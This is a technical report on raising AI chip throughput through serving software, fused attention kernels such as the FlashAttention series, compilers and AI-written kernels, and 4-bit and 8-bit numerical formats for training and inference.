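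Smaller caches leave room for more users and reduce the data the chip reads for each one. In the 70-billion-parameter example, halving the cache would make room for 100 users instead of 50, each served at the same speed, so total output would double. Siavashi and colleagues saw a similar effect on an H100 with 94 gigabytes of memory. With 16,384 tokens of context per user, only four users of Qwen3-32B fit, and the compute circuits were 24% busy during the main multiplications. With 2,048 tokens, 32 users fit and the circuits were 73% busy, although half of each matrix instruction was still padding. DeepSeek's models shrink the cache by compressing keys and values, and lower precision shrinks both the cache and the parameters.

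Caches also take up space when they are idle. While an AI agent waits for a program to finish, its cache stays in the chip's memory unless the serving software moves it. NVIDIA's software can move it to the CPU's memory or to storage. When possible, it also sends each request to a chip that already holds the relevant cache, which avoids repeating the prefill. In Siavashi and colleagues' tests, prefill with over 99% of the prompt already in the cache ran at 23% of peak, down from 92%. Using the cache is still worthwhile because the chip skips nearly all the work.

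Finally, engineers can fuse a whole model into a single kernel. Launching a kernel takes about 5 microseconds, which is a significant delay when each kernel does little work. Siavashi and colleagues calculate that launches take up about 30% of decode time for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, compared with 1.3% of prefill time. Removing them would make decode at most 1.4 times as fast, and recording the launches in advance already achieves part of that gain. A single kernel can also divide work more evenly. One of Llama's multiplications splits into 96 pieces, which leaves 36 of the H100's 132 processor blocks idle, and none of the 59 usable ways to divide it in NVIDIA's library fills every block. *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* (Barber, 2026) reports that the startup Flapping Airplanes has demonstrated a framework for such "megakernels".

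These gains overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total. *NVIDIA Slashes DeepSeek v4 Token Costs By Up To 5x* (Mujtaba, 2026) reproduces an NVIDIA chart in which split serving, widely spread experts, 4-bit numbers and multi-token prediction together raise throughput on Blackwell chips by a factor of 20, compared with 8-bit serving that uses none of these methods. A company that already uses most of them has much less left to gain.

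### Software gains on unchanged chips

According to Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training*, improvements to serving software raised DeepSeek R1's throughput per megawatt on GB200 racks fourfold between October 2025 and January 2026, with prompts and replies of about 1,000 tokens each. NVIDIA made 38 major optimizations and used 1.4 million GPU-hours to test them. More than 90% of the optimizations also apply to other models.

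Mujtaba doesn't give the speed per user at which the fourfold gain applies, and other figures for roughly the same period differ. NVIDIA reports up to 2.8 times the throughput per chip over the three months, with 4-bit numbers both before and after. It credits shorter delays between kernels, better use of the Tensor Cores and faster exchanges between chips. In another post, NVIDIA reports a gain of up to 5 times over four months for work that needs quick replies. According to TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026), throughput per GPU doubled at some speeds in SemiAnalysis' benchmarks.

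A modest software improvement can multiply output several times over if output is compared at a high speed per user. In SemiAnalysis' May 2026 data, a B200 produced 3,047 tokens per second in total when each user received 100 tokens per second, but only 941 when each received 125. Suppose new software made every step 25% faster. The batch that used to give each user 100 tokens per second would now give each 125 and produce about 3,800 in total, about four times the previous 941. At 75 tokens per second per user, the same improvement would raise output by only about 65%. A company that runs its chips at slower speeds and with larger batches may therefore gain much less than fourfold.

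Large gains are also easier to find soon after a model comes out. Mujtaba reports that the cost of running DeepSeek V4 on GB300s fell from $0.30 to $0.06 per million tokens between April 30 and June 3, 2026, but the starting point was early software for a new model. The training record for DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s improved more slowly, by a factor of 1.5 over six months as NVIDIA worked on the software. AI systems now help speed up serving too. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes AI-optimized code that reached three times vLLM's peak throughput on B200s in November 2026, so even widely used software can leave a lot of room for improvement.

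### Idle chips

Some capacity is lost because chips have no work to do, which even the best serving code can't fix. Demand for chatbots rises and falls over the day, and companies need enough chips for the busiest hours. If average demand is 60% of the peak, 40% of the capacity is spare on average. Companies can fill it with work that isn't urgent, such as generating training data, but they rarely publish how much stays unused.

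More is known about losses across a whole site. In a sample budget for a 100-megawatt data center, NVIDIA assigns 20 megawatts to facility overhead, 10 to losses in the racks, and 10 to failures, restarts and saving progress, which leaves 60 for AI work. A seventh of the 70 megawatts that could run AI work is therefore lost to interruptions. These are round planning figures, but Beam's training run lost a larger share of its time, 23%, to interruptions and other uses of the cluster.

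Data centers also reserve power for brief peaks that their racks seldom reach. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* advertises software that shifts this power between racks, so that a site can run up to 40% more GPUs. That would help a company that has more chips than it can power, but it would not increase the output of chips that already have enough power.

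### AI workers and reinforcement learning

If AI systems take over much of AI research, the number that a fixed stock of chips can run will depend on how efficiently the chips serve them. At the rates SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek R1, a million GB200s could run about 51 million copies at 91 tokens per second each, 5 million at 164, or 110,000 at 286. A company could use better software to run more copies or to make each copy faster. Fewer, faster copies may be better for research in which each step depends on the last.

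There would be far fewer real research agents, because they work with much longer contexts than R1 had in this test. Agents also use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, according to data from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, cited in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026). SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 GB200 vs GB300* reports a test closer to such work, which replays coding-agent sessions. Each chip processed about 30,000 tokens per second, at 111 tokens per second per user. Dividing these suggests 270 agents per chip, but this is probably much too high, because most of each request comes from the cache and the total appears to include those tokens.

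Serving speed also affects how quickly companies can train models with reinforcement learning. In this training, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. The model generates these attempts like any other output, so decode often takes most of the accelerator time they require. Cognition, which makes coding agents, uses NVIDIA's serving software to scale up its reinforcement learning, according to Mujtaba. No customer is waiting for the attempts, so developers can run them in large, efficient batches, although a few very long attempts can delay the rest.

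Faster decode shortens only the part of training that generates attempts. If generation takes 70% of the time and becomes three times as fast, the whole process becomes 1.9 times as fast. The remaining time goes to grading and to updating the model, where training efficiency matters more. For tasks such as long software projects, much of the time can also go to running the model's code and tests, which faster decode doesn't shorten.

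## How do better kernels and compilers recover lost speed?

Kernel writers recover speed mainly by moving less data and by keeping different parts of the chip busy at the same time. Researchers have used both methods in FlashAttention, a kernel for computing attention. They have published four versions since 2022, each to overcome a different bottleneck.

### Why plain attention is slow

For every token, a model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Attention compares each token's query with the keys of the other tokens to get scores, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the values. If Q, K and V are the tables of queries, keys and values for N tokens, the steps are:

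S = QKᵀ (an N by N table of scores)

P = softmax(S) (each row becomes positive weights that add up to 1)

O = PV (the output)

A plain program runs a separate kernel for each step. The first writes S to HBM, the second reads S and writes P, and the third reads P. For 8,192 tokens, 128 numbers per list and a two-byte format, Q, K, V and O take up only 2.1 megabytes each, but S and P take up 134 megabytes each. On a B200, the count for this one operation is:

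| | Plain attention | One combined kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Q, K and V, writing O | 8 MB | 8 MB |
| Writing and reading S | 268 MB | 0 |
| Writing and reading P | 268 MB | 0 |
| Time to move the data | 68 µs | 1 µs |
| Time for matrix arithmetic at dense peak | 15 µs | 15 µs |

Plain attention is therefore memory-bound and can reach at most 22% of peak. A kernel that never writes out S and P is compute-bound. The 8 megabytes are a minimum because this kernel reads the keys and values many times, though an on-chip cache can serve most of the repeat reads.

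### Tiles and the running softmax

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) cuts the tables into tiles that fit in the small memory beside the arithmetic circuits. The kernel takes a tile of queries and a tile of keys, computes their scores, applies these to the matching values and then discards the scores.

Softmax makes this difficult because it replaces each score s with e^s divided by the sum of e^s over the whole row, and the kernel can't compute that sum until it has processed the last tile. Programs also subtract the row's largest score from every score first, so that the exponentials don't overflow. This doesn't change the weights, but the kernel can't determine the largest score until the last tile either.

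The solution is to keep running values and correct them. For each query, the kernel stores the largest score so far (m), the sum of exponentials so far (ℓ) and the weighted sum of values so far (o). When it reaches a new tile with scores s and values v, it updates all three:

m_new = max(m, largest s)

ℓ_new = e^(m − m_new) × ℓ + sum of e^(s − m_new)

o_new = e^(m − m_new) × o + sum of e^(s − m_new) × v

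After the last tile, the kernel divides o by ℓ. Suppose a query has scores of 1 and 3 in the first tile and 5 and 2 in the second, and the corresponding values are 10, 20, 30 and 40. After the first tile, m is 3, ℓ is 1.135 and o is 21.35. The second tile raises m to 5, so the kernel multiplies the old ℓ and o by e^(3−5), or 0.135, and adds the new terms. That gives ℓ = 1.203 and o = 34.88, so the output is 28.98. Applying ordinary softmax to all four scores at once gives the same output.

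The result is exact, apart from rounding, because e^(s−3) × e^(3−5) equals e^(s−5). The correction gives every old term the value it would have had if the kernel had used the final maximum from the start.

Training needs the attention weights again in the backward pass. FlashAttention recomputes them tile by tile from the stored row statistics, which takes more arithmetic but less time. Dao and colleagues measured the forward and backward passes on an A100 for a version of GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens of text. Compared with standard attention, arithmetic rose by 13%, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

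They also worked out that, with d numbers per list and room for M numbers in the small memory, plain attention's traffic grows in proportion to Nd + N², and FlashAttention's to N²d²/M. Both still grow with the square of the text's length, but FlashAttention's traffic is lower because d² is usually several times smaller than M. They proved that no exact method can improve on FlashAttention's growth rate for every size of small memory.

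### Four versions on three chips

The table gives the share of 16-bit peak that each version reached.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | 25–40% | | |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | 50–73% | 35% | about 20% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | | 75% | does not run |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | | | 71% |

Once HBM traffic was no longer the main problem, other parts of the chip became bottlenecks. An A100 can do 312 TFLOP/s of matrix arithmetic in its Tensor Cores but only 19.5 TFLOP/s of other arithmetic, so an operation outside the Tensor Cores takes 16 times as long. *FlashAttention-2* removed some of these slower operations, for instance by dividing by ℓ only at the end. It also spread each long text over more processor blocks and reduced the exchange of data within each block.

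FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of peak on an H100, where good matrix multiplication kernels reach 80–90%. The H100 can load data and multiply matrices while its other circuits do other work, but FlashAttention-2 didn't use this ability. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) assigned some threads (streams of instructions) only to loading data. It split the rest into two groups that take turns, so that one group computes softmax while the Tensor Cores multiply matrices for the other. In one test, taking turns raised the speed from 570 to 620–640 TFLOP/s. The finished kernel reached 740 TFLOP/s.

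FlashAttention-3 cannot run on a B200 because the B200 doesn't support the H100's matrix instructions. FlashAttention-2 runs, but NVIDIA reports that FlashAttention-4 is 3.6 times as fast on long texts, which implies that FlashAttention-2 reaches only about 20% of the chip's peak speed. FlashAttention-2's top speed roughly doubled from the A100 to the B200, while the chips' peak speed rose sevenfold.

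Human experts took a long time to close the gap. NVIDIA introduced the H100 in 2022, but FlashAttention-3 did not come out until July 2024. Blackwell followed in 2024, and the FlashAttention-4 paper came out in March 2026, about eight months after its developers released a first version of the code.

### What changed with Blackwell

*FlashAttention-4* explains the new bottleneck by counting clock cycles. Each processor block of a B200 can do 8,192 matrix operations per cycle, twice as many as on an H100. But each cycle it can still compute only 16 exponentials and read only 128 bytes from its small memory.

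For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, matrix multiplication takes 2,048 cycles on an H100 and the exponentials take 1,024, so a kernel can finish the exponentials while the multiplication is still running. On a B200, each takes 1,024 cycles, so the Tensor Cores sit idle whenever the two don't fully overlap. In the backward pass, matrix multiplication takes 2,560 cycles but traffic to the small memory takes 3,328, so the kernel can reach at most 77% of peak even with perfect overlap.

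FlashAttention-4 has several remedies:

- **Exponentials in software.** The kernel computes 10–25% of the exponentials on general-purpose circuits that would otherwise have spare time. It splits a power such as 2^3.7 into 2^3 × 2^0.7. Multiplying by 2^3 only requires adding 3 to the exponent part of the stored number, and a short polynomial approximates 2^0.7. The polynomial's largest error is about 600 times that of the hardware unit, but rounding the result to 16 bits causes a far larger error in either case.
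- **Fewer corrections.** The kernel rescales its running values only when the maximum has risen enough to require a correction of more than 256-fold. Until then it keeps using the old maximum for both ℓ and o. The choice of maximum cancels when the kernel divides one by the other, so the output stays exact.
- **Less traffic in the small memory.** The backward pass keeps more intermediate results in Blackwell's new Tensor Core memory. Pairs of processor blocks also share one of the inputs to each multiplication. Together with a rearrangement of one step, sharing cuts the traffic from 3,328 cycles to 2,688, only 5% more than the arithmetic.
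- **Long jobs first.** When a model ignores later tokens, as language models do, tokens near the end of a text need more work than those near the start. Starting with the longest pieces avoids leaving a few blocks busy after the others finish. This gained 4–14% in tests on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

The result is about 1,605 TFLOP/s, or 71% of peak. That is up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library. NVIDIA has since adopted many of the same methods in cuDNN, which now performs about as well. If the practical limit is 80–85% of peak, 16-bit attention on a B200 could become at most about 1.2 times as fast as this.

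Engineers are still working on that remainder. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) describes a kernel that sets each row's maximum from the first tile and recomputes the few tiles where this fails a numerical check. AI agents have also beaten FlashAttention-4. Hardware designers respond to such bottlenecks too. The GB300 computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, so computing them in software helps less there.

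### The general techniques

FlashAttention combines common kernel-writing methods. One is fusion, which means doing several steps in one kernel so that intermediate results are never written to HBM. If a program scales a 134-megabyte table, adds a constant and applies a simple function in three separate kernels, it reads and writes the table three times, which takes about 100 microseconds on a B200. A fused kernel reads and writes it once, in 34 microseconds. Fusion saves less in training, because the program often has to store the intermediate results for the backward pass anyway.

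Tiling raises the number of operations per byte. A matrix multiplication kernel that computes a T-by-T tile of the output uses each number it loads T times. Doubling T halves the memory traffic but quadruples the space the output tile needs, so on-chip memory limits the tile's size.

Kernels hide the remaining data movement by overlapping it with computation. While the Tensor Cores work on one tile, other threads load the next into a second buffer. Kernel writers also try to remove even very short gaps between tiles. *TLX.ops* (Simpson, 2026) describes a Blackwell matrix multiplication kernel from Meta that starts the next tile before the previous result has left the chip's Tensor Core memory. Signaling the end of each tile without waiting for it cut the running time for one matrix size by 2.2%.

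Finally, engineers can specialize a kernel to one input shape. A general kernel has to check whether each tile extends past the edge of the matrix, and its tile size may leave some processor blocks without work. A kernel for known dimensions can skip the checks and divide the work evenly. Meta's kernels, tuned for shapes that occur in real workloads, are up to 1.4 times as fast as the chipmakers' libraries. But a new model or chip may need new kernels.

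### What compilers automate

Writing every kernel by hand would take too long, so most AI programs rely on compilers, which translate a description of the computation into code for a particular chip.

| Compiler | What the programmer writes | What the compiler decides |
|---|---|---|
| XLA (Google) | A whole model, usually in JAX or TensorFlow | Which steps to fuse, how to arrange data in memory |
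| torch.compile | A model in ordinary PyTorch | Which steps to fuse; it then generates kernels, often in Triton |
| Triton (OpenAI) | One kernel, as operations on tiles | How to assign threads, move data and choose instructions |
| TVM (Apache) | The computation, separately from the plan for running it | The plan, often by searching through many options |

Compilers do much of this work very quickly. Klaiber (2026), in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, notes that a compiler can assign data to on-chip memory in milliseconds and compare a few hundred tilings in seconds. Automatic fusion also works well when each output number depends on only one number from each input.

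Attention is harder to fuse because softmax needs the whole row. Fusing it requires keeping a running maximum and sum, a change to the algorithm that ordinary fusion rules don't produce. Programmers can write that algorithm in Triton, but the compiler still chooses the instructions and their timing. FlashAttention-4 was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version on the B200, even though the Triton version used instructions specific to that chip.

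Apache TVM (2026) attributes this kind of shortfall to how much hardware detail a compiler hides from the programmer. Hiding the details works for established kernels and chips, but new ones often require the programmer to control them. Kernel writers therefore use lower-level languages. FlashAttention-4 is written in one of these, CuTe-DSL, which lets programmers work in Python with nearly full control of the chip. Its forward kernel compiles in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 for FlashAttention-3, so a person or an AI agent can test many more variants in a day.

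### Do AI agents make compilers unnecessary?

In 2026, some engineers began to argue that AI agents could write low-level code directly, without the tools that make it manageable for people. In *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*, maderix lays out the case for giving an agent a specification and a target chip and skipping the compiler's intermediate steps. Sul and Ré (2026) argue for a similar view in *Retire the Abstractions*, based on their work at Stanford. In 2025 they built a software layer to help write megakernels, but still spent a couple of months on timing errors between threads. A year later they used agents to write a megakernel for a mixture-of-experts model and deleted the layer.

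In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra translate kernels written in Triton into PTX, the low-level language that NVIDIA's tools turn into machine code. Their system checked each attempt for errors, compared its outputs with the original's on random inputs, measured its speed and returned the results to the model for another try. The baseline was Triton's own output with the best settings for each chip.

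| Operation | Chip | Speed relative to Triton |
|---|---|---|
| Simple activation functions | All three tested | About 1.0 |
| Matrix multiplication, 16-bit | H100 | 0.83 |
| Matrix multiplication, 8-bit | H100 | 1.61 |
| Convolution, 8-bit | B200 | 2.23 |
| FlashAttention, 16-bit | B200 | 1.37 |
| BitDelta, with one-bit parameters | B200 | 3.34 |

The model did best where it could reorganize the work in ways Triton doesn't attempt. For BitDelta, it unpacked the one-bit parameters straight into the form the Tensor Cores accept. For convolution, which slides a small window over an image, it reused the numbers that neighboring windows share. It also translated randomly generated programs correctly and followed the code when a kernel's name and comments were misleading, so it did not depend on recognizing well-known kernels.

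Some of these figures are the best of several runs. Over five runs, FlashAttention averaged 1.24 times Triton's speed, with a range of 1.08 to 1.37. Even the fastest run was well below FlashAttention-4's 2.1 to 2.7 times, although the two comparisons used different Triton kernels. Models have also only recently become able to match Triton's speed. On 16-bit matrix multiplication under the same conditions, GPT-5.4 reached 0.73 times Triton's speed, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.97, and GPT-6 Astra was the first to match it.

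Correctness is a bigger obstacle than speed. Random tests can miss rare errors, so Costa and colleagues also tried accepting only kernels that the program Volta could prove equivalent to the original. Volta did not support many newer instructions, and under this rule FlashAttention fell from 1.37 times Triton's speed to 0.78, and matrix multiplication from 1.03 to 0.24. After the researchers extended Volta, it could verify ten of the twelve common kernels and six of the ten from recent papers without restricting the model. The extension increased the code that users have to trust from 42,000 lines to 60,000, and Volta still treats computer arithmetic as exact, so it doesn't check rounding.

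Those who expect compilers to survive mostly accept that agents will write kernels. Klaiber compares compilation to video encoding, which a language model does by calling an existing program rather than doing the calculation itself. In a November 2026 post that Barber quotes, TVM's developers argue that agents need shared tools for checking memory access and timing between threads, so that each agent doesn't have to build its own. They have also defined TVM's internal language in the proof checker Lean. In their view, "we may no longer need a compiler that actually compiles anything", but the infrastructure around it would remain.

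The main disagreement is whether that shared layer helps agents find fast code or limits them. Together AI found some evidence that it limits them when it built an agent-based compiler. Its agents spent about 20% of their time reading source code, but they reached higher speeds with the full source than with a simplified internal representation, which couldn't express some of the optimizations. Giving the agents expert strategies at the start also worked less well than simply asking them to make the model run as fast as possible.

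Compilers are already changing to suit agents. OpenAI has used its coding agent, Codex, to help remove automatic rules from Triton, including one that merged a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction. That rule could slightly change a kernel's results, and such rules can cause small edits to change a kernel's speed greatly and unpredictably. OpenAI added the merged instruction explicitly to its own kernels that needed it.

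Most code will probably still use ordinary compilers because they are cheaper than searching for a faster kernel. Triton compiles a kernel in milliseconds, while Costa and colleagues spent roughly $5 to $12 on each matrix multiplication or convolution kernel. That is little for a kernel that runs constantly. If a chip costs $3 an hour, a $15 search that makes a kernel 1.24 times as fast pays for itself after about 21 hours of running the new kernel on one chip. A large cluster can recover the $15 within minutes, but a researcher who runs an experimental kernel only a few times may never recover it.

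## How much does lower numerical precision add?

Lower precision raises a chip's peak speed, whereas better kernels bring a program closer to that peak. On NVIDIA's newest chips, the peak for 4-bit arithmetic is four to six times that for 16-bit. Whole training runs speed up much less, usually by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, and the resulting models are slightly worse at predicting text.

### How a number divides its bits

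A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some bits hold an exponent, which sets the range, and the remaining bits (the mantissa) set the precision. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits, so it covers a very wide range, with neighboring values at most 0.8% apart. A common 8-bit format has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and its largest value is 448. The 4-bit format, FP4, has 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit. It can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

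Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. The same memory and wiring also deliver twice as many numbers when each takes half the bits. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) gives the speed of each format relative to BF16, which implies these dense peaks:

| Format | Bits per number, including scales | GB200 (TFLOP/s) | GB300 (TFLOP/s) | Size of a 70-billion-parameter model |
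|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 140 GB |
| MXFP8 (8-bit) | 8.25 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 72 GB |
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | 4.5 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 39 GB |

Both chips also support 6-bit numbers, but only at the 8-bit speed, so these save memory without speeding up arithmetic.

Lower precision speeds up memory-bound work because the chip has fewer bytes to read. A B200 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the 70-billion-parameter model in BF16, but 4.9 milliseconds in NVFP4. The limit for a single user therefore rises from 57 tokens per second to about 200.

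### Sharing a scale

FP4's largest value, 6, is only 12 times its smallest nonzero value, which is too narrow a range for the numbers in a model. Engineers therefore divide the numbers into small blocks and store a scale factor for each block, chosen so that the block's largest number becomes 6.

Take a block of four numbers whose largest is 2.4. The ideal scale is 2.4 / 6, or 0.4:

| Original number | 0.12 | −0.45 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
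|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 0.4 | 0.3 | −1.125 | 2 | 6 |
| Nearest FP4 value | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 6 |
| Multiplied by 0.4 again | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

If the last number were 24, the scale would be 4 and the other three numbers would all round to zero. With smaller blocks, such an outlier affects fewer numbers.

MXFP4, an open industry format, uses blocks of 32 numbers and allows only powers of two as scales. In the example, it would have to round the scale up to 0.5, and the four numbers would come back as 0, −0.5, 0.75 and 2. NVFP4, NVIDIA's format, uses blocks of 16 and stores each scale as an 8-bit floating-point number. It can store a scale of 0.406, so the numbers would come back as 0.20, −0.41, 0.81 and 2.44. These scales cover a smaller range than MXFP4's, so NVFP4 adds a 32-bit scale for the whole matrix. Computing that scale takes extra time, because a kernel has to find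 the largest number in the matrix before it can convert any block.

NVIDIA compared the formats by training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Loss, the usual measure of quality, is lower when a model predicts the next token better. It was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss.

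### What stays in higher precision

A "4-bit" training run uses 4 bits only for the inputs to most of its large matrix multiplications. The Tensor Cores add up the products in 32 bits. Attention, normalization and the output layer stay in BF16 or higher. The program also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the parameters, because most updates are too small to change a 4-bit number.

NVIDIA recommends leaving about 15% of the other layers in higher precision too, mostly those near the end of the model. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer methods make this unnecessary. They found that an 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in 4 bits still diverged (its loss rose out of control) after about 300 billion tokens.

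Other safeguards reduce rounding errors:

- **Random rounding.** Ordinary rounding turns a gradient (a number that guides a parameter's update) of 0.1 into 0 every time. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, so the average is still 0.1.
- **Mixing.** A Hadamard transform spreads outliers across a block. For instance, it turns 24, 0, 0, 0 into 12, 12, 12, 12. Applying it to both inputs of a multiplication leaves the exact product unchanged.
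- **Square blocks.** Training reads a parameter matrix by rows in the forward pass and by columns in the backward pass. A single scale for each 16-by-16 square ensures that both passes use the same rounded parameters.

These safeguards take time. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that in a GB200 test, the main body of an 8-billion-parameter model ran 21% faster without the mixing step and with the last layers in 4 bits. The paper proposes a scale format with a wider range to make both safeguards unnecessary, but the NVIDIA software it tested doesn't support that format.

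### Does training still work?

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic in 2024. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites DeepSeek-V3 as a demonstration that 8 bits are enough for frontier models. By September 2025, NVIDIA was describing 8-bit training as widely adopted.

There are now several tests of 4-bit training:

| Model | Training text | Format | Compared with | Increase in loss |
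|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B (2025) | 10 trillion tokens | NVFP4 | 8-bit | Under 1%, then just over 1.5% at the end |
| Nemotron-H 8B (2026) | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | Under 1.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B mixture of experts (2026) | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | Under 0.81% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, mixture of experts (2026) | 2 billion | MXFP4, simulated | BF16 | 0.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550B mixture of experts (2026) | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 continuations | Under 0.4% on average |

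Higher loss doesn't always lower benchmark scores. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for its 8-bit counterpart. It did slightly better in mathematics but worse in coding, at 56.7% against 59.5%. NVIDIA suspects that noise in the tests explains the coding result.

The largest test is in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). NVIDIA copied its 550-billion-parameter model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens of training, switched each copy to BF16 and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The gap between the copy and the original run was still widening when the first two comparisons ended. The measured gap may therefore understate the difference from a model trained in BF16 throughout, which NVIDIA didn't train.

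Nemotron 3 Ultra also diverged twice. The first divergence came at about 8 trillion tokens, after engineers tried to save time by adding up some gradients in 16 bits instead of 32. Returning to 32 bits fixed it. They never found the cause of the second, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching to BF16 didn't stop it, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not the immediate cause. They went back to an earlier copy of the model, began lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) sooner, and ended training at 20 trillion tokens.

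Engineers work to remove even small increases in loss because making up for them can take much more training. In NVIDIA's comparison of formats, closing a gap of one percentage point in loss took 36% more text. At that rate, a 0.4% gap would require about 13% more training, and a 1.2% gap about 45% more, enough to cancel most of a 1.5-fold speedup. This rate comes from one model and will differ at other scales.

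Switching to BF16, a higher-precision format, for the last phase of training takes little extra compute, and NVIDIA found that it closes much of the gap.

Better recipes can also help, but they take a long time to test. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better early on. An AI agent searching for better recipes would face the same delay, whereas it can test a kernel's speed in seconds.

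MLPerf's training benchmark requires each entry to reach a set level of accuracy. NVIDIA used NVFP4 for every language model it entered in November 2025, with the last few steps at 8-bit precision. According to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, the company used the format again in 2026 for large and small models. These runs last minutes, so they are better evidence of speed than of stability over trillions of tokens.

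### How much faster is a whole run?

| Test | Speed relative to BF16 |
|---|---|
| One layer, at the largest sizes tested (GB200) | 3.3–3.6 |
| Training models of 3.3 to 11 billion parameters (B200) | 1.48–1.68 |
| Training an 8-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA's software (GB200) | 1.47 |
| The same model, fastest custom kernels (GB200) | 2.02 |
| Model updates in reinforcement learning, standard 4-bit software | 0.96 |
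| The same updates, reworked software | 1.39 |

The single-layer result comes from *Normalized Architectures are Natively 4-Bit* (2026), the B200 results from *Quartet II* (2026), the two GB200 training results from *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, and the reinforcement learning results from *miniTE* (2026).

A simple calculation accounts for most of the difference between the speedup of one layer and that of a whole training run. Suppose matrix multiplication takes 70% of a BF16 training step, as in Llama 3 405B. If all of it ran four times as fast, the step would take 30% + 70%/4, or 47.5%, of its original time, making it 2.1 times as fast. Leaving 15% of the multiplications in BF16 reduces the speedup to 1.8 times. If finding scales and converting numbers adds another 5% of the original time, the speedup falls to about 1.7 times. The GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic would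 raise this only to about 1.8 times.

Better kernels can reduce the overhead of converting numbers between formats. The fastest ones in *Format-Aware Fusion* combine conversion with the step that produces the numbers. But speed and accuracy can conflict. One custom version was almost twice as fast as BF16 but ended with 2.1% higher loss. NVIDIA's software, with the last four blocks in BF16, was 1.44 times as fast as BF16 and ended with 0.9% higher loss. The slower version could be the better choice after counting the extra computing needed to make up for the higher loss.

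A faster format can lower MFU while raising output. In the same tests, BF16 training reached about 44% of the GB200's BF16 peak. The custom version was almost twice as fast but reached only about 22% of the 4-bit peak.

### Running models with fewer bits

Lower precision often helps more when a company runs a model, because smaller parameters and caches leave room for more users. *ReQAT* (2026) measured up to 3.1 times as many tokens per second on a B200 in NVFP4 as in BF16. When both versions fit in memory and served the same number of users, NVFP4 was only 1.8 to 1.9 times as fast. Eight chips running Reflection's Beam could hold 11.7 million tokens of context in BF16 and 19.1 million in NVFP4, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

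The easiest method is to train in 16 bits and round the parameters afterward. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that rounding does more harm to models trained on more text per parameter. A likely reason is that such models store more information in each parameter. The harm also grows exponentially as bits are removed. For some of the smallest models they tested, training on more text made the rounded version worse.

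Developers can avoid much of this damage by training the model to adapt to rounding before they release it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this approach for the expert parameters, which take up most of the model's memory. In the later stages of training, DeepSeek rounded these parameters to 4 bits, then converted them to 8 bits for the arithmetic. Converting from 4 to 8 bits loses no information, so DeepSeek could reuse its 8-bit training software unchanged. When the model generates attempts for reinforcement learning, it uses the 4-bit parameters directly.

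### How low can precision go?

Kumar and colleagues also tried to work out the best precision for training. They trained 465 small models at 3 to 16 bits and found that fewer bits act like fewer parameters:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N is the number of parameters, P is the number of bits and γ is a constant fitted to the results. The cube appears because the researchers rounded three sets of numbers: the parameters, the values passed between layers, and the attention keys and values. The exponential term is tiny at high precision, so removing bits saves computation and barely raises the loss, but the term grows quickly at low precision. If the computation needed for training is proportional to P, the best choice is 7 to 8 bits, whatever the compute budget. The researchers estimated that going below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large to reach the same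 loss.

*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) later revised parts of this. It found that Kumar and colleagues' formula, which they had fitted to integers, fits floating-point training poorly at low precision, and it concluded that the best precision rises with the computing budget.

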